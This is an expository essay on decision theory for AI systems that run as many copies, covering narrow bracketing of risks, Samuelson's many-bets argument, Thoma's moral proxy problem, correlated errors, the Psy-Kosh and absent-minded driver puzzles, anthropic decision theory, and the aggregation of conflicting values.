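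When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined gambles to another 86 people, all of them chose B and C. In another version, they divided the amounts by 50 and let one respondent in ten play for real money, and 60% still chose A and D. They explain the pattern with prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. People judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, and an extra dollar matters less the further it is from that point. A gain of $240 therefore feels more than a quarter as good as a gain of $1,000, which favours A. A loss of $750 feels more than three quarters as bad as a loss of $1,000, which favours D.

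### Which attitudes to risk are safe to apply narrowly

A chooser can make this mistake without being cautious about gains and adventurous about losses. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009) proved in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* that caution whose strength varies with the amounts is enough. They measure caution by the risk premium, which is a lottery's expected value minus the certain amount the chooser finds equally good.

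Suppose a system scores each payoff by its square root. A coin toss between $0 and $100 has an average score of 5, as good as $25 for certain, so the risk premium is $25. If we add $300 to both prizes, the toss is as good as about $348.20 for certain, and the premium falls to $1.80. Now we offer the system two independent decisions:

- a coin toss between $0 and $100, or $26 for certain;
- a coin toss between $300 and $400, or $348 for certain.

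A narrow evaluator takes the $26 and the second toss, and ends up with $326 or $426. The opposite choices would give $348 or $448, which is $22 more either way. The system is risk-averse in both decisions, but it gives up a lot of expected money to avoid the first toss when it could have avoided the second for much less.

The general proof uses the same construction. If adding a fixed amount to all of a lottery's prizes changes the risk premium, we offer a certain amount slightly above what the lottery is worth to the chooser where the premium is large, and slightly below it where the premium is small. The chooser takes the certain amount in the first case and the lottery in the second. Swapping the two choices leaves the risk unchanged and gains the chooser nearly the whole difference between the premiums. The proof assumes only that the chooser can compare all lotteries, prefers more money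 to less, and values each lottery the same as some certain amount, so it doesn't require the chooser to maximise expected utility.

Only constant absolute risk aversion avoids the problem, because the risk premium then stays the same whatever amount we add to the prizes. For someone who maximises expected utility, utility must then be either linear in money or of the form −exp(−rx), up to the choice of zero and unit. The second is a product form like those in the previous section, since exp(−r(x + y)) = exp(−rx) × exp(−ry). When the gambles are independent, the expectation of this product is the product of the expectations, so the system can choose the best option in each decision separately.

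This no longer works when the gambles are correlated. Suppose one gamble pays $11 on heads and loses $9 on tails, and another does the reverse on the same coin. A sufficiently risk-averse narrow evaluator refuses both, although taking both would earn $2 for certain. Rabin and Weizsäcker note that a series of correlated gambles can lead any narrow evaluator who isn't risk-neutral to a dominated result. They also show that even a system that puts 99% of the weight on total earnings and 1% on each result separately will choose a dominated combination for some pair of independent decisions, unless its risk aversion is constant.

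To see how often people choose such combinations, Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the 1981 experiment with 190 people, mostly students, at University College London. The small-stakes versions used £2.40, £7.50 and £10. The researchers emailed participants a day ahead to promise them £22 for coming, so that a loss would feel more like losing their own money.

| Version | Participants | Share choosing the dominated pair |
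|---|---|---|
| Small stakes, real money | 53 | 28% |
| Small stakes, hypothetical | 44 | 34% |
| Stakes 100 times larger, hypothetical | 48 | 54% |
| Small stakes, real money, with the four combinations already added up | 45 | 0% |

They also surveyed a representative sample of Americans, using hypothetical payoffs. In the original problem, 66% chose the dominated pair when they saw two decisions, and 6% did when they saw the combinations. In three new problems with even-odds gambles, participants made dominated choices in 40% to 50% of cases, at an average cost of $50 or $75. In one of these problems, 29% still chose the dominated pair when they saw the combinations. Narrow evaluation can't account for this, and Rabin and Weizsäcker have no good explanation for it.

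Their statistical model attributes about 89% of decisions to narrow evaluation. It assumes that everyone has the same preferences, which is surely false. But a separate comparison that lets preferences differ in any way still finds that broad evaluation could explain at most a third of the choices in the problems it covers. Mathematical skill made no significant difference to how narrowly people evaluated. A designer who infers users' attitudes to risk from their separate choices will therefore mostly measure how they treat decisions in isolation. A later section covers similar tests on language models.

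### One favourable bet or a hundred

People may also change their minds about a bet when offered many copies of it at once. Samuelson's 1963 article *Risk and Uncertainty* describes how he offered colleagues at lunch a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One of them refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would take a hundred such bets. A hundred tosses win $5,000 on average, and the chance of losing money overall, which requires winning 33 or fewer, is about 0.04%.

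Samuelson considered this a fallacy, at least for someone who maximises expected utility. His theorem says that if the colleague would refuse a single toss at any level of wealth that the hundred tosses might bring him to, he should also refuse the hundred. After playing 99, he would rather skip the last toss however the others went, so 99 tosses are better than 100. By the same reasoning, 98 are better than 99, and so on down to none.

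The condition about wealth is easy to overlook. The colleague might, for example, count each dollar of overall loss as heavily as $3.50 of overall gain. One toss is worth ½ × 200 − ½ × 3.5 × 100 = −75 to him, so he refuses it. Two tosses are worth −25, so he refuses those too, as Samuelson says the colleague did. Three are worth about +56, so he accepts. The theorem doesn't apply to him because once he is $200 ahead, he would take another toss, which could no longer put him behind.

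Samuelson allowed for exceptions of this kind in a footnote, and later economists worked out when they arise. According to *Samuelson’s Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* (Whelan, 2024), the most general conditions come from *Adding Risks* (Ross, 1999). Someone who refuses one bet will accept a large enough number of them if there is a limit to how much utility they can lose but none to how much they can gain.

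Whelan shows that increasing the number of bets can also make someone less willing to accept them. Many economists assume that people become less risk-averse as they get richer. One utility function that fits this assumption is −1 divided by wealth. Someone with this utility needs at least $401 to accept one of Samuelson's tosses, but $1,103 to accept eleven. With $1,102 they would take one and refuse eleven, because losing all eleven would leave them with $2, where losing another dollar reduces utility far more than it would at higher wealth.

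Samuelson thought the colleague really wanted to divide a risk rather than multiply it. A hundred tosses that each win $2 or lose $1 have the same average total gain, $50, as one toss that wins $200 or loses $100. But the standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically fall from the average, drops from $150 to $15. A hundred full-sized tosses raise it to $1,500 and the largest possible loss from $100 to $10,000. A designer who wants to reduce risk by running more copies of a system should therefore check whether the copies divide the same total stake or add new ones.

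### How many bets make an agent nearly risk-neutral

Samuelson's argument assumes expected utility, which rests partly on the disputed independence axiom. Armstrong (2009), in *Expected utility without the independence axiom*, drops the axiom and argues that an agent with many bets ahead of it should still behave almost as if it maximised expected utility. The argument takes a utility scale as given and measures all gains on it. It makes these assumptions:

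- The agent decides whether to accept each of n independent lotteries. Each has the same positive mean β and a standard deviation below some limit K.
- The agent is not risk-loving, so a lottery with a positive mean is never better than receiving its mean for certain.
- A lottery whose spread is small relative to its mean is worth nearly its mean. More exactly, for any fraction ε there is a fraction δ such that a lottery with mean μ and standard deviation below δμ is better than (1 − ε)μ for certain. The same δ must work for every positive μ.

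If the agent accepts every lottery, the total has mean nβ. Because the lotteries are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up to less than nK², so the total's standard deviation is below K√n. The mean grows faster than √n, so once n is larger than (K/βδ)², the standard deviation is below δ times the mean. By the third assumption, accepting everything is then better than receiving (1 − ε)nβ for certain.

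If the agent refuses more than a fraction ε of the lotteries, the combined mean of the rest is below (1 − ε)nβ, and by the second assumption they are worth no more than that mean. Refusing that many is therefore worse than accepting everything. Armstrong extends the proof to lotteries with different means, as long as all of them are above β. The agent must then accept lotteries whose means add up to at least a fraction 1 − ε of the total.

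The argument may require many bets. Suppose each bet has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of up to 10, and the agent values a total at 95% of its mean or more when the total's standard deviation is below a tenth of its mean. The argument then applies only after (10/0.1)² = 10,000 bets. It also requires the limit on each bet's standard deviation, because a single enormous gamble can outweigh thousands of small ones.

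Armstrong's conclusion depends mainly on the third assumption, which constant risk aversion violates. If a lottery's outcomes are normally distributed, an agent with utility −exp(−rx) values it at its mean minus r/2 times its variance. With r = 0.02, a lottery with mean 100 and standard deviation 10 is worth 1% less than its mean. One with mean 10,000 and standard deviation 1,000 has the same relative spread but is worth nothing to the agent. Such an agent never approaches risk neutrality, and if it refuses one bet, it refuses any number of independent copies. We can reject this attitude as unreasonable for large totals, but anyone who accepts it has no reason to accept Armstrong's conclusion.

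### Whether the system acts for a user or for its controller

The number of decisions to evaluate together depends partly on whom the AI system serves. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma imagines an automated rescue centre that can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Every life counts the same, so a risk-neutral centre chooses the second accident, where the team saves 1.5 people on average. Thoma expects that many people would choose the first after careful thought, and she finds nothing irrational or immoral in that. She finds their choice even harder to object to if the chance of saving three is 34%, although the team would still save slightly more people on average at the second accident (1.02).

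But suppose a designer has to choose one rule for a hundred such cases with independent outcomes. Always taking the safe option saves 100 people. Always taking the risky one saves 150 on average, and Thoma puts the chance of saving fewer than 100 below 0.5%. The chance is about 0.04%, as for Samuelson's colleague, because it is the same bet. In each case, the risky option is equally likely to save two more people than the safe one or one fewer.

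Thoma's second case is a self-driving car on a British dual carriageway. A pedestrian is stumbling at the roadside, and a car carrying two people is coming up behind in the other lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills both people in the other car. Its own passenger is safe either way. Changing lanes causes fewer deaths on average, 0.002 against 0.003, but many people would stay in lane to rule out killing two. Over 100,000 independent cases, always staying in lane kills 300 people on average, compared with 200 for always changing. Thoma puts the chance that always changing kills more than 250 at about 0.7%.

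She concludes that a rule for a large number of cases should be close to risk-neutral. How large the number must be depends on the margin between the options. In the rescue with a 34% chance, a hundred cases are far too few, because the risky rule would still save fewer people than the safe one about 46% of the time. It takes roughly 27,000 independent rescues to bring the chance of saving fewer below 1%.

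Samuelson's theorem allows an agent to refuse the risky rule for all hundred rescues if it has constant risk aversion over the total number of lives saved, x, with utility −exp(−rx). But for such an agent to refuse even one of these bets, each additional life saved must be worth over 38% less than the one before. The eleventh life would then be worth less than 1% of the first. Few people who prefer the safe option in a single emergency would accept that valuation across a hundred emergencies.

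Thoma treats the single decision and the rule for many cases as belonging to different people, so she doesn't accuse anyone of inconsistency. The person who would otherwise have made the decision, such as a car's owner, may face it once in a lifetime, while a designer or regulator chooses for the whole fleet. Choosing between them means deciding whose agency the system extends, which Thoma calls the moral proxy problem.

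One argument for the user's point of view is that reasonable people differ in how much risk they accept, and companies and governments should not impose one attitude on everyone. Cars could then have adjustable risk settings. Where that isn't possible, a designer could follow a principle that Thoma takes from the philosopher Lara Buchak and use the most cautious of the reasonable attitudes. Another argument is that users may have to watch an accident and live with the memory. It also seems unfair to hold them responsible for a choice that they didn't control and that makes sense only when considered together with many others.

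The users also wouldn't necessarily agree to the common rule out of self-interest. In these two cases, one car's rule doesn't change the risks another car faces, so a risk-averse owner gains nothing from the others' risk neutrality. A traffic jam is different, because everybody may gain if all cars follow the same rule.

The argument for the controller's point of view is that allowing caution in every single case almost certainly leads to more deaths overall. Designers decide for the whole fleet, and they could serve each user separately only by ignoring this foreseeable result. Thoma also borrows an argument about luck from Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin. Two owners may use identical cars in the same way, but only one meets the stumbling pedestrian. Blaming that owner alone seems unfair, which is a reason to hold the whole group, or the company, responsible. The drawback is that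 governments or companies gain control over decisions that individuals used to make, and impose some choices that most people would reject even after reflection.

Sharing the responsibility doesn't settle how to design the system, because the car needs one rule and the two points of view can lead to different ones. Thoma doesn't choose between these points of view in general, but she points out that standard AI design, which maximises the expected value of an objective, implicitly adopts the controller's.

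Neither side gives much weight to the people in danger. Suppose you know that you are one of the four people the centre might save, but not which one. The safe option gives you a 1/4 chance of survival, and the risky one gives you 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. This comparison favours the risky option even in a single rescue. The argument won't persuade someone who knows they are the person at the first accident, whom the safe option would certainly save, and the centre does know who is where. But it makes the user's attitude to risk seem less important when the user isn't the one at risk.

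### When the luck is shared

Thoma assumes throughout that the repeated cases are independent. If one coin flip decided all hundred rescues, the risky rule would save either 300 people or nobody. The average would still be 150, but the risky rule would have a 50% chance of doing worse than the safe rule.

Weaker links have a large effect too. If n results each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their total is nσ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ). The number of people saved in one risky rescue has a standard deviation of 1.5, so the total for a hundred independent rescues has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √100 = 15. If every pair has a correlation of only 0.1, this rises to 15 × √10.9, or about 50. Relative to its average, the total is then as unpredictable as the total for about nine independent rescues. Adding more rescues with the same correlation can never make the total more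 predictable, relative to its average, than the total for ten independent ones.

The correlation alone doesn't determine how likely the risky rule is to do worse. In each row of this table, the rule saves 150 people on average.

| How the hundred rescues are linked | Standard deviation | Chance of saving fewer than 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 15 | 0.04% |
| Usually independent, but with a 10% chance that one coin decides them all | 50 | 5% |
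| A shared success rate that varies around 50% in a bell shape, with correlation 0.1 | 50 | about 17% |
| A shared success rate of either 25% or 75%, equally likely | 76 | 49% |
| One coin decides them all | 150 | 50% |

The second and third rows have the same correlation and spread, but a bad result is more than three times as likely in the third. In the second, a bad result nearly always means nobody survives.

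Shared luck also breaks Armstrong's proof. The standard deviation of the total now grows in proportion to n, as the mean does, so adding bets can't make the relative spread as small as we like. In the third row, even a million rescues would leave about a 16% chance of doing worse than the safe rule.

A risk-neutral controller can ignore correlation, because it doesn't change the average. But Thoma's case for risk neutrality relies on the risky rule being almost certain to do better. When outcomes are correlated, a controller who cares about the worst outcomes has a reason to be cautious about the total, even with thousands of cases. Such a controller may do better by using several systems. Suppose two unrelated models each handle fifty rescues, and a separate coin flip for each model decides all of its cases. The chance of saving fewer than 100 people falls from 50% with one model to 25%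 with two, and the average stays at 150.

### When copies of one model share errors

Copies of one model use the same method to estimate the chances, even when the events themselves are independent, such as two rescues in different weather or two pedestrians stumbling. If the centre's estimate of 50% is too high in one case, it is probably too high in many similar cases. The fourth row of the table shows the effect this can have. The rescues' outcomes are independent given the true success rate, but they all depend on that same unknown rate. Similarly, suppose the self-driving cars all underestimate the speed of approaching traffic, and the real chance of a fatal crash when changing lanes is 0.2%. Over 100,000 cases, always changing lanes then kills about 400 people on average, compared with 300 for always staying.

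Shared errors are most likely when copies see similar inputs, rely on the same sensor or database, or receive the same faulty update. Random variation in a model's answers makes copies disagree more often, and averaging over many answers reduces that part of the error. It does nothing about a mistaken assumption that all the copies have learned. Different models can share errors too, if their developers trained them on the same data. (A later section covers a separate effect, which is that copies of one program tend to make the same choice.)

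A designer can look for shared errors by grouping past decisions into batches, for example by day or by region. If batches of a hundred rescues have a standard deviation of about 50 lives instead of 15, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.1. But this method can't detect an error that affects every batch equally. If the true success rate were 25%, the standard deviation would be only 13 and the rescues would look independent. The average would reveal the error, because it would be 75 lives per batch instead of the predicted 150. The designer should also compare predicted success rates with actual ones, separately for each kind of case. It can take a long time to find out which rule is safer when events are as rare as the crash in the lane change. In 10,000 cases, there would be about ten crashes if the estimate of 0.1% is right and about twenty if the real figure is 0.2%.

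## Valuing a choice that many copies make at once

When an AI system runs as many copies, the copies can do badly as a group even if each one estimates its chances correctly. Copies of one program that receive the same input make the same choice, apart from any randomness the program uses. If we score each copy's choice separately, we can easily give every copy full credit for a result they all produce together.

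### One decider or nine

The clearest example involves people instead of programs. Psy-Kosh, a user on the forum LessWrong, devised it, and the post *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem* restates it. Ten people who care about the same charity go into separate rooms, and an organiser tosses a fair coin. On heads, the organiser picks one of them at random as the decider. On tails, nine become deciders. Everyone learns whether they are a decider, but not how many others are. Each decider says yes or no, and the charity receives one donation.

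| | Heads (one decider) | Tails (nine deciders) |
|---|---|---|
| All deciders say yes | $100 | $1,000 |
| All deciders say no | $700 | $700 |
| Deciders disagree | Impossible | $0 |

If the ten agree beforehand that every decider will say "yes", the charity gets ½ × 100 + ½ × 1,000 = $550 on average. If they agree on "no", it gets $700, so "no" is the better plan.

Now suppose you are one of the ten and learn that you are a decider. The chance of this was 0.9 on tails and 0.1 on heads, so the probability of tails is now 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. If all deciders choose alike, saying yes seems to be worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = $910, which is more than $700. But every decider can make this calculation, on heads as well as on tails, so they will all say yes, and the charity will get $550 on average.

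The 90% is correct. To see where the $910 comes from, imagine 1,000 games in which everyone says yes. The charity gets $1,000 in about 500 of them and $100 in the rest, for a total of $550,000. But people learn that they are deciders on 500 × 9 + 500 = 5,000 occasions. If each decider counts the whole donation, every $1,000 donation gets counted nine times, and the total comes to $4,550,000, or $910 per occasion.

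We can correct this by dividing each donation equally among the people who decided it, as one comment on the post does. A decider's expected share is then 0.9 × 1,000/9 + 0.1 × 100 = $110 for yes and 0.9 × 700/9 + 0.1 × 700 = $140 for no. These are a fifth of $550 and $700 because a game has five deciders on average. That average doesn't depend on what the deciders say, so ranking the two plans by equal shares always gives the same order the ten people would have chosen beforehand.

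The 910 would be the right number to compare with 700 if each decider's answer triggered a separate donation. Nine yeses on tails would then bring $9,000, and nine noes would bring $6,300. Yes would be worth $4,550 on average and no $3,500, which are five times 910 and 700. A designer should therefore find out whether each copy's choice adds a separate result. It does when a thousand copies of an assistant help a thousand users with separate spreadsheets, but not when the copies vote on a single question.

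Some people would still defend saying yes. If you are a decider and all deciders choose alike, the expected donation from yes is $910. The plan loses money in the games where you are not a decider, because tails then has a probability of only 10% and yes brings in $190 on average instead of $700. Averaged over both cases, yes brings in $550. The dispute is over whether people who know they are deciders should still give weight to possibilities they have ruled out. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends updating on evidence about one's own position. It argues that a poor fit with a theory of choice is no reason to give up a rule for forming beliefs that has its own justification. A designer can mostly avoid this dispute by writing the program before the coin lands, when no possibility has been ruled out.

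### The absent-minded driver

One program can also make the same choice several times in a row without knowing how often it has done so. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver planning the way home from a bar. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. The second leads home, worth 4, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and the driver can't remember whether one has already gone by. Piccione and Rubinstein mention an older interpretation of such problems, in which the decision maker is an organisation whose agents share the same interests and follow common instructions. Copies of a program that start each task with no memory of earlier ones are in much the same position.

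A driver who always exits gets 0, and one who always continues gets 1. Choosing at random is better. If the driver continues with chance p at each intersection, the expected payoff is

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p².

This reaches its maximum of 4/3 at p = 2/3. Randomising helps because the same rule applies at both intersections, and only a random rule can continue at one and exit at the other.

Copies that act at the same time can benefit from randomness for a similar reason. In an example from the comments on Psy-Kosh's problem, ten deciders can't communicate, and a charity gets $1,000 for each one who says yes but nothing if all ten do. Without randomness, they all answer alike and the charity gets nothing. If each has about a 77% chance of saying yes, the charity gets almost $7,000 on average. A navigation assistant that sends every driver down the same side road has this problem too.

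The puzzle about the driver arises at the intersection. Under the best policy, the driver reaches the second intersection on two trips out of three, so three in every five arrivals are at the first. On reaching an intersection, the driver should therefore believe with probability 0.6 that it is the first one. Suppose the driver now reconsiders p for this intersection and any later one. The expected payoff seems to be

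0.6 × [4p(1 − p) + p²] + 0.4 × [4(1 − p) + p].

This expected payoff is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 for keeping to the plan. But a driver who continues with probability 1/3 at every intersection gets only 1 on average. The plan made in the bar no longer looks best, even though the driver was certain to reach an intersection and still wants the same things.

Part of the error is that the 0.6 is correct only for a driver who continues with chance 2/3. Using the right belief for each policy helps but doesn't solve the problem. The expected payoff then becomes (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), as derived in a comment on Wei Dai's post *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009), and is highest at about p = 0.53. The numerator is twice V(p), because every trip that pays anything passes through both intersections and is counted twice. The denominator is the average number of arrivals per trip.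 The driver is therefore maximising the payoff per arrival, although only the payoff per trip matters.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny there is any paradox. They argue that a driver at one intersection can determine only what happens there, and must take the chance of continuing at the other as given. Suppose that chance is 2/3. Exiting now is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 at the first intersection (a 1/3 chance of 4 and a 2/3 chance of 1) and 1 at the second, so its average value is also 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. The driver is indifferent and has no reason to abandon the plan.

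However, Wei Dai notes that passing this test doesn't make a policy the best one, because several policies can pass it. No policy passes if the driver can't randomise. A driver who always continues would rather exit, since exiting is worth 2 when both intersections are equally likely. A driver who always exits must be at the first intersection and would rather continue. Yet always continuing is clearly better than always exiting.

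Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, replied that nothing forces the driver to treat the chance of continuing at the other intersection as fixed. They ask why a driver should regard a change of mind as a single event when the same situation will come up again. This is a strong objection if the driver is a program, because the same code runs at both intersections. They also imagine a driver who uses a program to compute the rational policy and can, at each intersection, replace it with a program that uses some other fixed chance of continuing. If the original program's chance is 2/3 and the driver believes that any earlier option to replace it was declined, switching to 1/3 looks like a gain from 1.6 to 1.8. But a driver who reasons this way would switch at the first intersection and get 1 on average instead of 4/3.

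Dividing the credit works for the driver too. Armstrong's post *Correlated decision making* (2009) proposes that if a result takes N linked decisions, each should get 1/N of the credit. The payoffs of 4 and 1 both take two decisions, so the first intersection gets half of V(p). The second gets half of 4(1 − p) + p, but only on the share p of trips that reach it. For p = 2/3, the first gets 2/3 and the second gets 2/3 × 1 = 2/3, for a total of 4/3. The two amounts always add up to V(p), so maximising their sum gives the best policy.

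Here the shares have to be added over the trip, not averaged over arrivals. An average works in Psy-Kosh's game because there are five deciders on average under either plan. But the driver's average number of arrivals, 1 + p, depends on the policy, and dividing by it gives the wrong answer of about 0.53 again. An average goes wrong when a choice affects how many decisions there are, as it does with the stages of a life in Schwarz's examples.

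A reader of Armstrong's post objected that equal shares are arbitrary. Giving all the credit to the first or last decision leads to the same total. Armstrong agreed and said he had chosen the simplest version. A designer who can calculate the value of the whole policy therefore doesn't need shares.

### Armstrong's anthropic decision theory

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) develops a general method for such problems. Anthropic reasoning draws conclusions from the fact that one exists, or from not knowing which of several observers one is. An agent that follows the theory finds the decisions linked with its own, then chooses as if it controlled all of them. It weights possible worlds by their objective probabilities, which are those someone outside the experiment would use. In Psy-Kosh's problem, the agent therefore keeps the coin's probability at 1/2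 and compares 550 with 700. The absent-minded driver maximises V(p) without needing the probability of being at the first intersection.

The theory doesn't settle what the copies should care about, and this can change their decision. Suppose a fair coin creates one copy on heads and two on tails. Each copy can buy a coupon for £x that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Since the copies can't tell their situations apart, they all buy or all refuse.

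| What each copy cares about | Expected value if all copies buy | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| A single cause that all the money goes to, or the copies' total welfare | ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x | £0.67 |
| The copies' average welfare | ½(1 − x) − ½x | £0.50 |
| Its own welfare, counting whichever copy exists on heads as itself | ½(1 − x) − ½x | £0.50 |
| Its own welfare, with an even chance that heads creates the other copy instead | ½(1 − x) − ¼x | £0.67 |

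At a price of £0.60, copies that serve a single cause should buy and copies that care about their average welfare should refuse, even though they agree about the coin. Armstrong concludes from the last two rows that selfishness is not a stable concept, since the copies in both rows care only about themselves. He also shows that the average depends on who is included: if the copies care about the average welfare of a large population, the highest price rises to almost £0.67.

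Designers of AI systems usually want all copies to promote one overall utility, so the first row is the natural choice. Even then, results don't always multiply with the number of copies. Two coupons on tails bring the cause twice as much money, but nine yeses in Psy-Kosh's game bring only one donation.

Armstrong derives these prices from three principles:

- An agent can commit itself to a later decision, unless its later self forgets the commitment or has different preferences.
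- The history of a problem doesn't matter if the agents, choices, probabilities and utilities are the same.
- Two situations call for the same decisions if the same linked choices are possible in both and lead to the same utilities for each agent.

Copies with a common goal need only the first principle if a single agent existed before the copying, and the first two if no such agent existed. Only selfish copies need the third.

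Armstrong describes anthropic decision theory as the anthropic version of two more general theories, updateless decision theory and functional decision theory. Under updateless decision theory, an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made any observations. Under functional decision theory, an agent treats its choice as the output of a function that other systems may also be computing, and picks the output with the best consequences overall. Wei Dai applies the updateless approach to the driver by representing the trip as a short program that calls the agent's decision function at each intersection with a random input. The agent works out that it does best if the function returns "exit" for a third of the possible inputs. The calculation never uses the probability of being at the first intersection, which Wei Dai admits makes it less satisfying as an account of what the driver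 should believe.

### The causal objection

Causal decision theory judges an action only by its effects. One copy's choice doesn't cause another's, so a causal decision theorist can object that choosing as if one controlled all the copies rests on a false belief. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* notes that the driver's two decisions are correlated only because of an imperfect memory. The case therefore raises the problem without any duplicates or predictors of behaviour.

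The objection is strongest when copies are selfish. In an example from the discussion of Psy-Kosh's problem, Jimmy and Jenny can each take one piece of chocolate or give the other three. Whatever Jenny does, Jimmy ends up with one more piece if he takes one than if he gives Jenny three. If both reason this way, each gets one piece instead of three. Two copies of a selfish program that follows causal decision theory would do the same.

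Copies with a common goal can also settle on the worse of two outcomes. Suppose a decider in Psy-Kosh's game expects all the other deciders to say yes. Saying yes is then worth $910, and saying no is worth only 0.1 × 700 = $70, because on tails the charity gets nothing if the deciders disagree. If the decider expects the others to say no, yes is worth $10 and no is worth $700. Causal decision theory therefore allows everyone to say yes or everyone to say no, although everyone saying yes brings the charity $150 less on average.

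Armstrong replies that even causal decision theorists would want other agents, including their own future copies, to follow his third principle. Selfish agents can treat the principle as a deal that benefits them all if they all keep it. An ancestor of several agents would want its descendants to cooperate, even if each descendant would rather make an exception for itself. An AI developer is in the ancestor's position. Writing the program causes every copy's choices, so a developer who follows causal decision theory should also compare whole policies.

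This leaves open whether a copy that is already running has a reason to cooperate. A causal theorist says it would gain by taking its chocolate while the other copy gives. We can answer that this outcome is impossible for exact copies that don't randomise, but this answer fails once the copies differ. Armstrong doesn't claim that his theory is ideal for such agents, only that following it brings certain gains.

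### When copies are not quite the same

Two language models with the same weights may have different instructions, conversation histories and random seeds, so we need to know which of their decisions are linked. Decisions are linked if they would change together. Similar behaviour isn't enough to show this. Two companies' navigation apps may both recommend the motorway, but if one company changed its rule, the other's app would still recommend the motorway. A developer can test for links by changing the program's instructions or training and checking in which situations the choices change.

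Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on which combinations of decisions two agents can reach. A linking is self-confirming if the agents make it true by believing it. In his example, the copies serve a single cause, and he changes the coupon problem by giving each copy an even chance of liking the coupon's colour. A copy that likes the colour values the coupon £0.05 more. At a price of £0.60, copies that believe they will decide alike value the purchase at £0.10, or £0.15 if they like the colour. They all buy, so the belief is true. If each considered only its own coupon, the values would be −£0.10 and −£0.05, and they would all refuse.

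At £0.68, the copies would stop deciding alike if they believed that they did. With that belief, they would value the purchase at −£0.02 without the extra 5p and £0.03 with it, so some would refuse and others would buy. Without the belief, they would all refuse. We therefore can't find out which decisions are linked just by checking how often copies agree, because their choices may change once they take the link into account.

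Decisions can also be partly linked. Armstrong's post splits such problems into a case where the decisions match and one where they are opposite. Suppose two selfish programs in the chocolate example match with chance c. Giving brings a program 3c pieces on average, because it receives chocolate only if the other program also gives. Keeping brings c + 4(1 − c), because the program ends up with one piece if the other also keeps and four if the other gives. Giving is better if c is above 2/3. But c has to be the chance that the other program would match whichever choice this one makes. Two programs that each keep their chocolate 99% of the time usually agree, but one may still keep its piece when the other gives.

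The 2017 paper doesn't give a general method for decisions that are probably, but not certainly, linked. It also assumes that agents already have a way to divide the gains from cooperation. When their decisions could be linked in several ways, each favouring a different agent, the agents have to negotiate first.

Aumann, Hart and Perry rely on the best plan also being the best action at the time, but this can fail if the driver's information is structured differently. In the original problem, each intersection belongs to exactly one group of intersections that the driver can't tell apart. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board drops this requirement and constructs a case where the best plan and the best action differ. He also shows that an agent with more information may do worse than one with less. A developer should therefore test the whole policy again after giving copies extra clues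 about their situation.

### What developers tell their models

At least one developer, Anthropic, asks its models to think about policies directly. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic says that Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to, so it suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a message in a given context and asking "what response policy would be best overall". Claude should refuse some tasks even if only one sender in a million would use the answer to harm others. It can help with other tasks even if most senders have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefits are large. Anthropic also warns that copies of a model have the same weights, so their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound.

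OpenAI handled uncertain intentions differently in the first version of its *Model Spec*, a May 2024 document describing how its models should behave. In one example, a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, and OpenAI wanted the model to assume good intentions and answer. If the user were a thief posing as a shopkeeper, OpenAI would regard this as misuse by that person and could act against their account. This approach holds the individual user responsible, whereas in Anthropic's exercise the model weighs the effects on everyone who might ask.

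If the effects of replies add up, valuing the whole policy and valuing a single reply lead to the same conclusion. Suppose an answer is worth 1 unit to each of 999,999 honest senders but lets one other sender do 10 million units of harm. The policy of answering has a total value of about −9 million, and a single answer has an expected value of about −9. In this case, imagining a million senders mainly helps stop a model from treating a very small chance as zero.

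The policy matters more when replies interact. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time and the refusals are independent, someone who asks a hundred times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. One answer may be enough to make the refusals useless. The policy can also change who sends the message. If a model tells anyone who claims to be a nurse which drug doses are dangerous, more people will make that claim. The developer then has to estimate who would ask once people know the rule, since records of past requests may include far fewer impostors.

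## Settling conflicts between values over a set of decisions

To compare whole policies, a developer has to give each one a single overall utility, which is hard when the system must respect several conflicting values. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) give the example of a content moderation system deciding whether to remove a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph, a historical record of war that shows a naked child and is in the public domain. Removing the post gets a favourable mark for protecting the child, a neutral one for public access and an unfavourable one for history. Keeping it gets an unfavourable mark for protecting the child and favourable marks for the other two.

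If the system counts favourable marks, keeping the post wins by two to one. If it forbids any option with an unfavourable mark, it can neither keep the post nor remove it. The marks are the same in both cases, so the results differ because of the aggregation rule, which turns scores on several values into one ranking of options.

Baum and Slavkovik distinguish three tasks that such rules perform:

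- Combining values: the system weighs dignity against historical memory from a single point of view.
- Combining moral theories under uncertainty: the developer doesn't know which theory is right and gives each a probability. Baum and Slavkovik's formula multiplies a theory's score for an option in each possible context by the joint probability of that theory and context, then adds up the results.
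- Combining people's views: the rule takes a ranking from each person and returns one or more options as the collective choice.

A rule that suits one task may not suit another. For example, a rule that adds amounts can't be used on rankings, because they contain no amounts. Baum and Slavkovik also argue that developers can't avoid difficult moral questions by asking the public, because somebody still has to decide who gets a say, how to measure their views and which rule to apply.

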